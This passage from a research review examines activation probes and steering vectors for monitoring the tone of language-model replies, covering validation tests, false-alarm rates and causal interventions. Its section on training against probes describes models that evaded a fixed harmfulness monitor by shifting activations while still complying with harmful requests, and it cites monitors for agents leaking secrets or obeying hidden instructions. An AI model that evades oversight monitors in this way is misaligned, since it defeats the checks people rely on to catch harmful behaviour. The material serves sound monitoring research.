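Suppose a user writes "You're completely wrong, and I'm certain of it", and the model is about to give a cautious reply. A direction extracted from texts that the model only read might measure the user's certainty, but a monitor has to measure the tone of the reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply, such as a user who is pleased to have put their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message, at the last token before the reply, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Measurements at the last token before the reply correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for measurements at the end of the user's message. Eight prompts is a small sample, but the result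 suggests that a monitor could give some warning of the reply's tone before the model starts writing.

In a further experiment with dialogues, they extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two sets were nearly at right angles. Neither was specific to the user or the assistant, since the vectors for a speaker's own emotion were similar whichever of them was speaking. If tone works the same way, a researcher who wants to monitor a model's answers should put the labelled texts in the assistant's turn. A direction extracted from texts in the user's turn is still usable if the model represents them as the current speaker's words, but using it during the assistant's reply needs a separate test.

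The layer affects this too. In early layers, the emotion vectors responded similarly to "feeling" an emotion and "not feeling" it, and the responses differed only in later layers. An early-layer direction for certainty might therefore miss negation, as Chen's word lists did.

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) found that emotion vectors depended more on how he extracted them than on which model they came from. He compared vectors extracted from passages that models read with vectors extracted from stories that they wrote, and measured agreement by whether the same pairs of emotions came out as similar. The correlation was 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between reading and writing may not explain all of this disagreement, because changing eight details within the story-writing method, including the number of prompts and the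 token position, brought the correlation down to 0.02–0.03. When Jeong applied one procedure to five families of models, the correlations between them were 0.74–0.92.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in all seven comparisons, vectors from generated stories were more distinct from one another than vectors from passages the model read. This may be an advantage, but stories about different emotions also differ in plot and vocabulary, which would make the vectors more distinct without making them better measures of emotion.

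### Are there emotional and logical kinds of assertiveness?

Tsujimura and Tagade applied much of this recipe to tone in August 2025 and concluded that assertiveness has two separable components. Their 645 rated texts came from five sources, and they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 five times, each time training on four sources and testing on the fifth. The average squared error on the held-out source fell from 61.11 after the first pass through the data to 1.94 at its lowest.

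They then removed the source directions from the activations and calculated how similar each text's activations were to every other text's. They split the texts at the rating that made the two groups' activations least similar. This cutoff left only 25 texts in the assertive group.

On a t-SNE map, which plots texts with similar activations near each other, the 25 assertive texts formed two clusters. Tsujimura and Tagade used ChatGPT summaries of the texts to label one cluster "emotional" and the other "logical". They connected the clusters to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory that distinguishes persuasion by evidence from persuasion by feelings and superficial cues. When they added 25 unassertive texts to the map, some overlapped with the emotional cluster and none with the logical one.

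Finally, they extracted a vector for each cluster, removed it from the activations, and checked how well the model still predicted the ratings. Removing the emotional vector worsened predictions for the unassertive texts and the emotional assertive ones. Removing the logical vector mainly affected predictions for the logical assertive texts.

The result is suggestive, but there is reason to doubt that these are two components of assertiveness. With 25 texts, each cluster's average comes from perhaps a dozen examples, and a t-SNE map of so few points can show groups that would not reappear in a new sample. The clusters might also reflect topic or genre, since texts that appeal to feelings tend to be about different things from texts that cite statistics. Removing the source directions would not remove topic differences within a source. The original hypothesis was that the components would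 be certainty and persuasion, so "emotional" and "logical" are interpretations made after the clusters appeared. A much stronger test would use a second sample and have people assign the labels before seeing the map.

The effects of removing the two vectors could differ simply because activations vary more along the emotional vector than along the logical one. Removing the emotional vector would then change the activations more and do more damage, whatever it represents. Khan and colleagues controlled for this in their study of emotions and sentiment by adjusting each removal to change the activations as much as removing random directions did. Removing the emotion directions still lowered their two models' accuracy on tweets by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions did, but the extra loss on film reviews was not statistically significant.

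Fine-tuning on the ratings may also have shaped the clusters. The experiment measured only predicted scores for existing texts, so it cannot show that removing either vector would make a model write less emotionally or less logically.

### One direction or several

Even if assertiveness has two components, a monitor might need only one direction. Adding the projections onto two directions, u₁ and u₂, gives

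h · u₁ + h · u₂ = h · (u₁ + u₂)

which is the projection onto a single vector. So if readers' ratings rise with both emotional and logical force, one direction can track the ratings. This is consistent with the report by Ji and colleagues that a single direction captures verbal uncertainty.

However, the direction has to come from a suitable mix of texts. Suppose emotional assertive texts lie at (2, 0), logical assertive texts at (0, 2) and unassertive texts at (0, 0). If 80% of the assertive training texts are emotional, their average is (1.6, 0.4), and the resulting unit direction is (0.97, 0.24). Emotional texts score 1.94 along it and logical ones 0.49, so a monitor with a threshold of 1 would catch the emotional texts and miss the logical ones. With an even mix, both would score 1.41. A researcher who tested the direction from the uneven mix only on more texts from the same collection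 would find that it caught four out of five assertive texts, and might not notice that the ones it missed were all logical.

The case for separate directions is stronger for steering. Steering against the balanced direction would reduce both components, but someone may want to remove an answer's emotional appeals while keeping its firm reasoning. The same argument supports separate probes for individual persuasion strategies. However, each extra direction needs its own labelled texts and its own controls for length and topic.

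Checking whether vectors from different datasets point the same way is not enough to settle the number of directions, because vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects. Braun extracted vectors for the same behaviours using seven types of prompt, and found that they pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors from written stories and from images. Within each model, the story and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15–0.31, yet they had similar effects on how the model interpreted faces.

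Low cosine similarity between an "emotional" and a "logical" vector would not prove that they do different things. The vectors may share the part that affects the output and differ in parts that later layers ignore. For example, if two vectors of length 1 each have a projection of 0.5 on a common direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is only 0.25. Low similarity could also come from noise, since unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

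A better test is to extract a vector from one dataset and use it on another. Maheswaran and Desarkar did this in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They extracted emotion vectors from texts written by a language model, then used them to decide which of two texts from another dataset expressed a given emotion. These vectors were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than vectors extracted from the second dataset itself, and often more accurate. However, they picked the best layer for each emotion and dataset, which inflates both sets of figures, and choosing between two texts is easier than deciding whether a single text crosses a threshold. Vectors from different datasets were also similar only in the middle and later layers, and in Gemma's early layers they sometimes pointed in opposite directions.

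The corresponding experiment for assertiveness would be to extract one vector from emotional texts and another from logical texts, then test whether each vector's ranking of the other kind of text matches readers' ratings. If both rankings matched, a single direction would be enough for monitoring. If each vector worked only on its own kind of text, a monitor would have to be trained on both kinds, and steering would probably need two vectors.

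## What a probe must show before it can monitor tone

A direction may separate the texts it came from almost perfectly and still be useless as a monitor, because a monitor has to judge new replies, from a model that changes, at a rate of false alarms that someone can afford. In this section, "probe" covers any direction whose projection serves as a score, including a difference-in-means vector. A probe for tone should pass these tests before anyone relies on it:

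| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Score topics, sources and formats left out of training | The probe tracks subject matter or genre |
| Train on random labels | The probe has memorised examples, or the dataset gives the labels away |
| Negate or paraphrase the texts | The score depends on particular words |
| Score the model's own replies | The direction works only on texts that the model reads |
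| Repeat the tests after updating the model | The activations have moved and the probe has not |
| Compare with a monitor that reads the text | The activations add nothing |

Most of the evidence on these tests comes from probes for other properties, such as harmful requests.

### AUROC

AUROC is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It counts a tie between a positive example's score, S₊, and a negative example's score, S₋, as half a correct ranking:

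AUROC = Pr(S₊ > S₋) + ½ Pr(S₊ = S₋)

Suppose three assertive texts score 5, 3 and 2, and two hedged texts score 4 and 1. The assertive text scores higher in four of the six assertive-hedged pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Adding 10 to every score would not change the AUROC, so a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold.

### New topics and formats

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues ran a clear version of the topic test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They trained probes to predict how strongly a model prefers one task to another, using tasks from 14 topics. On new tasks from familiar topics, predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When they left each topic out of training in turn and tested on it, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87, a much smaller drop than a probe that mainly recognised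 topics would have shown.

Rewording prompts can hurt a probe's performance more. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), activation monitors for harmful requests had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on prompts like those in their training data. On reworded prompts, one of these monitors, Latent Guard, caught only 23% of the harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate.

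A probe must also work on long text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did poorly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, a short harmful passage has little effect on the average. They got better results by using the score of the highest-scoring token or short window. The same choice matters for monitoring tone, because a long, careful reply may contain one reckless sentence. But the highest of 2,000 noisy scores will tend to exceed the highest of 200, so the threshold needs checking on long replies as well.

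The researcher must also choose the layer without looking at the test texts, because picking the best of many layers on the test set makes the result look better than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026) selects layers within the training data.

### Random labels

With enough adjustable weights, a probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that identify parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, which a probe can only learn by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points,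 so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the activations.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to a control task that rewards pure memorisation, because such a task does not resemble natural language. The control should match whatever shortcut is possible in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the memorisation control to a dataset in which an activation's position in a chain of reasoning could reveal its label. One control assigns a single random label to all activations at a position, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another.

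The likely shortcut for a tone probe is to identify the source of the text. A researcher could give each source a random label and train the probe to predict it. The score would show how easily the probe can distinguish sources such as Reddit posts and scientific papers. Shuffling the real ratings within each source would show how much of the probe's performance depends on differences between texts from the same source.

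A difference-in-means vector leaves little room for memorisation, but it depends on the prompts used to compute it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, keeping the task text identical, to get 36 directions per model. Two directions extracted with the same wording from different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but the average across different wordings was 0.37. Across four Qwen models, the choice of wording changed the correlation between the probe's AUROC-based score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. A direction with no information about testing also reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the two groups of test prompts differed in surface form.

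Someone extracting a tone direction with the instruction "be assertive" should also try several other wordings. Braun found that vectors pointing in different directions can have the same effect, so comparing how the resulting vectors rank a common set of texts is more useful than comparing their angles.

### Negation and paraphrase

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested probes on harmful statements and their negations. As a control, it replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". If "ttt" changes a probe's scores as much as "not" does, the probe is responding to the extra token rather than the negation. The replacement made the results worse, as it should, in models that represented the difference between statements and their negations well, but not in the others.

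A test for tone could compare "I'm certain it's Bournemouth" with "I'm not certain it's Bournemouth" and "I'm ttt certain it's Bournemouth". It should also include negations that make a sentence more assertive, such as "I have no doubt", because otherwise a probe could pass by treating every negation as a hedge. Readers need to rate the tone of any paraphrases, because rewording a sentence often changes its tone.

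### The model's own replies

Rated datasets mostly contain text written by people, but a monitor has to score text the model writes after a system prompt and perhaps a long conversation. That context can change the activations even when the property being measured stays the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe trained on activations from one prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83, out of 1, on other activations from that prompt. When researchers optimised the prompt for the task, the same probe scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Padding the prompt to the same length, without optimising it, had a similar effect.

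The decisive test is to collect the model's replies under the prompts it will be used with, ask readers to rate their tone, and compare the ratings with the probe's scores. Some of the replies should be to emphatic users, so that the probe cannot succeed by measuring the user's tone instead of the model's.

### Updates to the model

Companies often fine-tune or compress a model that already has a trained monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related properties on two small models, then tested the same probes after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, lowered AUROC by a median of less than 0.01. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, lowered it by a median of 0.04, and by at least 0.05 for 43% of the probes. Over all updates, AUROC fell by at least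 0.05 for 57% of the probes for private information, compared with 8% of those for refusal.

The information usually survived the update, since probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance. In a targeted test, Duan repaired all 111 stale probes by realigning the activations, without new labels. Moving a probe to a different model is harder. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that transfer was worse for sycophantic behaviour, partly because the correct labels differ between models. The same problem applies to tone, since two models may answer the same prompt in different tones.

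A probe's threshold can fail even when the probe still ranks examples well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect unsafe requests, using the probes' default threshold. The probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous in the original models, and 38–68% in models distilled from them.

### From a score to a warning

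The share of warnings that are right depends on how common the problem is. If a proportion p of replies have it, the monitor detects a proportion d of those and it wrongly flags a proportion f of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that 1% of replies are recklessly assertive, and that a monitor detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 10,000 replies, 100 are reckless and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. If 10% of replies were reckless, two-thirds of the flags would be correct. If 1% were reckless but the false-alarm rate were 0.5%, about 65% would be correct.

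Real monitors produce similar figures. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, trained a probe to predict when an AI agent under pressure from another agent was about to reveal a secret. The probe caught 82% of the leaks and flagged 5.5% of the model calls in conversations where the agent never gave in. The agent leaked the secret in about 2% of all calls, and 24% of the flags were correct.

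False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If each reply has a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of at least one after n replies is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after ten. In Raghav's test, conversations without a leak had a median of 23 calls, for which the formula gives 69%. The actual figure was 59%, because false alarms tended to occur in the same conversations.

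AUROC can hide these problems. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that predict whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in its data. One had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 19–20% on the test data at thresholds set for 10%. Being 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5% requires at least 59 independent negative examples, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A validation set for tone should therefore include many ordinary replies as well as assertive ones.

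### What a probe adds to reading the text

Anyone with access to a finished reply can judge its tone with an LLM or a trained text classifier. Gao points out that activations contain no information beyond the text the model has processed, because they are a fixed function of it. An ideal text monitor that saw the same text could therefore always do at least as well as a probe. This is especially relevant to assertiveness, which is defined by how readers perceive the text. A probe that labels a reply assertive is wrong if readers consistently find the reply mild.

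A probe might still be cheaper, give an earlier warning, or pick up something that actual text monitors miss.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that their probes used about a million times less computation than monitors built from language models, because the monitored model had already computed the activations. The probes had a similar AUROC to medium-sized language-model monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. Kramár and colleagues combined the two methods by using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the 8% of cases where their probe was least certain. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

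A classifier that counts words also takes very little compute, so a probe's low compute is not an advantage over every text monitor. But counting words often misclassifies tone, as it did with Chen's word lists, and a probe that passed the negation test would have an advantage in accuracy.

An early warning is possible because a probe can score the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) found that activations at this stage predicted the length of the coming response and the model's confidence in its answer. But a text classifier can read the prompt too. Several comparisons have tested both kinds of monitor on identical cases, most of them before the model replied:

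| Target | Probe's AUROC | Trained text monitor | Untrained text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent about to leak a secret, Qwen3-32B (Raghav) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Agent about to leak a secret, gpt-oss-20b (Raghav) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Model about to refuse (Gao) | 0.93 | 0.90 | – |
| Agent about to obey a hidden instruction (Gao) | 0.80 | 0.79 | – |
| Unsafe request, new dataset, four models (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*) | 0.67–0.84 | 0.64 | – |

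Gao's text monitors combine word statistics with forecasts from a second language model, while the others use only word statistics. Probes beat the untrained monitor by a wide margin but usually beat the trained ones only slightly. Most of their advantage over the untrained monitor therefore comes from training on labelled examples, as Raghav concludes. This weakens results such as that of *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026). Its activation-based detectors clearly outperformed GPT-4o-mini at predicting which answers a biased LLM judge would mark down, but GPT-4o-mini had no training for the task.

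Small differences in AUROC can still matter at a strict threshold. When Gao combined activations with the text monitor for refusals, detection at the 5% setting rose from 61% to 72%. A probe's warning may also come very late. Raghav's probe for Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.96 for the call about to leak in the development data, but 0.75 one call earlier. For predicting whether a conversation would ever lead to a leak, its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

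Gilg and colleagues provide the best evidence that text monitors can miss some of a model's states. They gave a model harmful and harmless replies under its default persona and under an evil one. Their preference probe scored harmless replies 4.52 points higher under the default persona, but scored harmful replies 1.15 points higher under the evil one. A classifier built on a separate text encoder scored the harmless replies higher in both cases, by 3.23 and 1.01 points. The persona was present in the text, but this classifier did not account for it. Experiments with emotion directions suggest that a state may also affect behaviour without showing in the words. A probe for such a state could be valuable, but it would not be monitoring tone.

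Probes can also be used on finished text without access to the model that wrote it. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) trained probes on the activations of language models as they judged summaries. For a fair comparison, it also used expert ratings to recalibrate the judges' own output. The probes agreed with experts better than the recalibrated output did in seven of eight comparisons. The same method might improve LLM judges of tone, whose agreement with readers is often mediocre.

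### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these uses. It studies character traits, mainly evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method needs only a trait's name and a short description. From these, a language model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes questions likely to bring out the trait and a rubric for an LLM judge. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. The researchers discard answers that do not show the intended behaviour, average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, and take the difference in means between the two sets of answers.

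The method is easy to apply to tone. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used its prompt-writing procedure for 240 traits, including "speculative", "dramatic" and "acerbic". It generated 2,400 answers for each side of each trait. It kept a trait only if the scores for enough of its prompt pairs differed by at least 50 points on the judge's 100-point scale.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested the vectors as monitors by using system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it and, in other runs, by varying the number of examples of the trait in the prompt. The projection at the last token before the reply correlated with the judge's score for the reply, with coefficients of 0.75–0.83. Most of this correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and the correlations were weaker among replies to prompts of the same type.

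An assistant's tone usually varies under one fixed system prompt, so correlations within a prompt type are a better guide to how a tone monitor would perform than the overall correlation. Suppose replies to one prompt score around 5 for evil and replies to another score around 90. A signal that only identifies the prompt will correlate almost perfectly with the scores overall, but not at all within either group. Anyone reading the prompt could make the same forecast. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports that persona scores rose linearly with how strongly a system prompt expressed a trait, but this too is evidence about reading prompts.

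The vectors tracked changes from training better. Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data that displayed the traits, and on data with mistakes in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, which can unintentionally change a model's character. The shift in average activations along a trait's vector had a correlation of 0.76–0.97 with the trait's strength after training. This shift measures a change in the whole model, so the noise in individual replies averages out.

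They also tried to reverse the changes by steering, subtracting the vector while the fine-tuned model generated text. This weakened the trait, but strong steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then tried preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. This limited the change in character and preserved more of the model's accuracy.

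### Training a model against its monitor

Training a model to lower a probe's score for an unwanted tone can make the probe useless without changing the text. The score depends only on the projection h · v, which the model might lower by shifting all its activations by the same amount along v, so that every reply falls below the threshold. Or it might represent tone along a different direction that v does not measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

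*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with probes for harmful content, in one model without its refusal behaviour and another with no safety training. When the probe stayed fixed, training soon moved the activations to the side of the probe's boundary that counted as harmless, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probe on the model's current activations, harmful replies became much less common and scores on general tests changed little. A newly trained probe could still detect harmful content about as well as before, so the information had not disappeared.

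Even then, training did not always produce the obvious behaviour. When asked how to make a bomb, one of the models gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". A model trained this way to sound less assertive might learn to avoid questions instead of hedging its answers. Readers' ratings of new replies can reveal such a change, and whether the probe still works, if the ratings are kept out of the training.

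## Tests of whether a direction causes the tone

A direction that works for monitoring is useless for steering if later layers don't use it. Suppose every assertive text gives the activation (1, 1) and every hedged text gives (0, 0). A probe that uses only the second coordinate separates the two groups perfectly. But if the model's output of "certainly" or "perhaps" depends only on the first coordinate, changing the second has no effect on the wording. The training texts can't show which coordinate affects the wording, because the two always change together. The difference in means, (0.71, 0.71) after scaling to length 1, would work as a steering vector, but only because of its first coordinate.

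Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mixture in a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each aligns with the probe, and by how strongly each affects the model's choice between answering "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing 54 of these shared features flipped 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

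Part of this gap is built in, because features had to affect the output to count as shared. The gap shrank to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Even so, a feature's alignment with the probe did not predict its influence well. The flips did not make the model more truthful. On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, so the removal mostly pushed the model towards saying "False".

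### What each intervention can show

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes what each kind of evidence supports. An accurate probe shows that a property can be decoded from a layer. An intervention shows that changing the activations there changes the behaviour, on average, for the prompts tested. It does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour this way, or that the same change would have altered a particular reply.

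| Intervention | What the researcher does | What an effect on the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a multiple of the direction | The direction can influence the output |
| Ablation | Removes the component along the direction, or replaces the activation with an average | The output depends on what was removed |
| Patching | Disrupts the input, then restores one activation from an undisturbed run | The restored activation is enough to bring back some of the behaviour |
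| Swapping | Inserts an activation from another example | The activation carries the property, provided that the output moves towards the donor's and swaps between similar examples have less effect |

Steering is the weakest evidence about a model's normal operation, because the model may respond to an added vector that it would never produce itself. Ablation removes information that is already in the model to test whether the model relies on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for properties such as parts of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the evidence needed to show that a model uses the information. The model must contain the information, and its performance must drop after the removal. The drop must be larger than the drop from removing an equal amount of random information, and putting the information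 back should restore performance. The removal itself can be incomplete, leaving some of the property behind, or unselective, damaging other properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures both completeness and selectivity.

Ablation and patching can give different results for the same component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why with logic gates. Suppose a model writes assertively if either of two components signals certainty. Ablating one leaves the tone unchanged, which could mislead a researcher into thinking that the model doesn't use that component, but restoring one after disrupting both brings the assertive tone back. If the model instead needs both signals, ablating either one removes the tone, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Real models also contain backup components that become active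 when researchers disable others. In one case the paper cites, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation revealed only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

Patching and swapping usually replace a whole activation, with everything it contains. To test a single direction, one can transfer only the component along it, as in a method that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes for probes:

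h becomes h + ((h′ − h) · v)v

where h′ is the donor's activation. For v = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2, 1) has a projection of 2. If the donor's projection is −1, the result is (0.2, −1.4), which has the donor's projection and keeps the rest of the original activation.

### Where a model's stated confidence comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (ICML 2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used all four interventions to trace how a model produces its stated confidence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Gemma first answered each question. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer again and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be correct, using ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and Gemma's next token identified the class.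 Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, of 0.12.

Gemma might compute the rating only when it reaches the final colon, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer ends, store the result, and retrieve it when the rating is due, which Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval. The request for a rating comes after the line break that follows the answer. A transformer takes in information only from earlier tokens, so Gemma must have made any evaluation stored at that line break without processing the request.

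The steering vector came from contrasting 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" with 25 that it had rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The vector was added at one token and one layer at a time, with a length of 6% or 15% of a typical activation. It raised or lowered the ratings most when added in layers 21–25 at the line break and in layers 30–35 at the final colon. It had no effect at the token after the line break, at an earlier colon in the instructions, or at the last token before the answer.

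For patching, they took 200 questions with high ratings and replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that Gemma could no longer tell what the answer was. The ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored one activation at a time from the undisturbed run and calculated

recovery = (patched − disrupted) ÷ (original − disrupted)

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered effectively none (−1.4%). If a rating had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered almost all of the lost confidence, as expected, because the model computes its rating directly from that token's last activation.

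The partial recovery does not rule out storage at the line break. The researchers restored one token at one layer, while the disrupted answer kept feeding into every other position and into the later layers of the line break. Kumaran and colleagues also regard cached retrieval as the main but not the only route to a rating. The experiment cannot show how much of the missing 76% each cause explains.

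Kumaran and colleagues used mean ablation to test whether the line break's activation was necessary for the ratings, replacing it with an average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated questions. This partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. The same replacement had an effect at the final colon only after layer 30, and had no effect at the token after the line break.

The results so far are also consistent with the line break storing the answer itself, with later tokens computing a rating from it. The swap experiment addressed this possibility by moving the line break's activation from one question to another. Low-rated questions received higher ratings when the activation came from a high-rated question, and the reverse swap lowered ratings, with the largest effects at layer 26. Swaps between two high-rated or two low-rated questions insert just as much content from another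 question, so they measured the disruption that any swap causes. Swaps between high-rated and low-rated questions had effects beyond this disruption. The paired questions and answers were matched for length but not for topic or difficulty, so the transferred signal might be something that correlates with confidence, such as how familiar the subject is.

Attention is the operation by which a layer brings in information from other tokens, and researchers can block it between chosen tokens. With a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, Kumaran and colleagues blocked three routes:

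| Blocked route | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | About 10%, the same as a control | – |
| Final colon reading the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break reading the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. In the original prompt, blocking the colon from reading the line break had no effect, probably because the hundred or more tokens between them had already passed the information on. When the researchers blocked every later token from reading the line break, 20% of the ratings changed.

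Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the stored signal merely repeats the probabilities that Gemma assigned to the answer's tokens while generating it. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, and adding the line break's activation at layer 40 explained a further 38%. They infer that Gemma makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the ratings were slightly worse than the average token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. *Wired for Overconfidence* also gives reason to doubt that this signal evaluates quality, since the components it traced are largely insensitive to correctness and lie later in the network than much of the fact retrieval.

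The line break played the same role when Gemma gave ratings from 0 to 100, when the questions came from mathematics or multiple-choice tests, and in the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but mean ablation there had no effect. Probes found information about confidence along the written reasoning, especially near its end, so the model could probably still get it from the reasoning after the ablation. Testing with ablation alone would therefore have missed the line break's role.

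These experiments concern stated confidence, not tone. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the answers, which were typically a few tokens long, and it found no hedging. This supports their conclusion, because the vector cannot have come from a difference in wording such as "maybe Bournemouth" versus "Bournemouth". But it also means that the answers lacked the variation that a study of tone needs. The interventions came after the answer was written, so they could change the confidence rating but not how assertively Gemma had answered. Only the steering experiment tested a direction, since the patches, ablations and swaps replaced whole activations. Whether the same vector would make free text sound more certain remains untested, as does the effect of telling the model to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly".

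### Whether confidence drives the choice to answer

A companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), looked at a decision instead of a rating. It tested whether a model's confidence determines if the model answers a question or abstains, using 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, in four phases.

In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose one of the four answers and was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice and rescaled that probability to match how often it was right. They also asked it to state its confidence.

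The second phase added "5" as an option for abstaining. GPT-4o chose it for 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1%. For each increase of 0.1 in the first-phase probability, GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a probability of about 0.77. The first-phase probability predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. It still left most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (1 would be perfect prediction). Stated confidence improved the predictions in all four models tested, although it was worse at predicting whether the answer was right.

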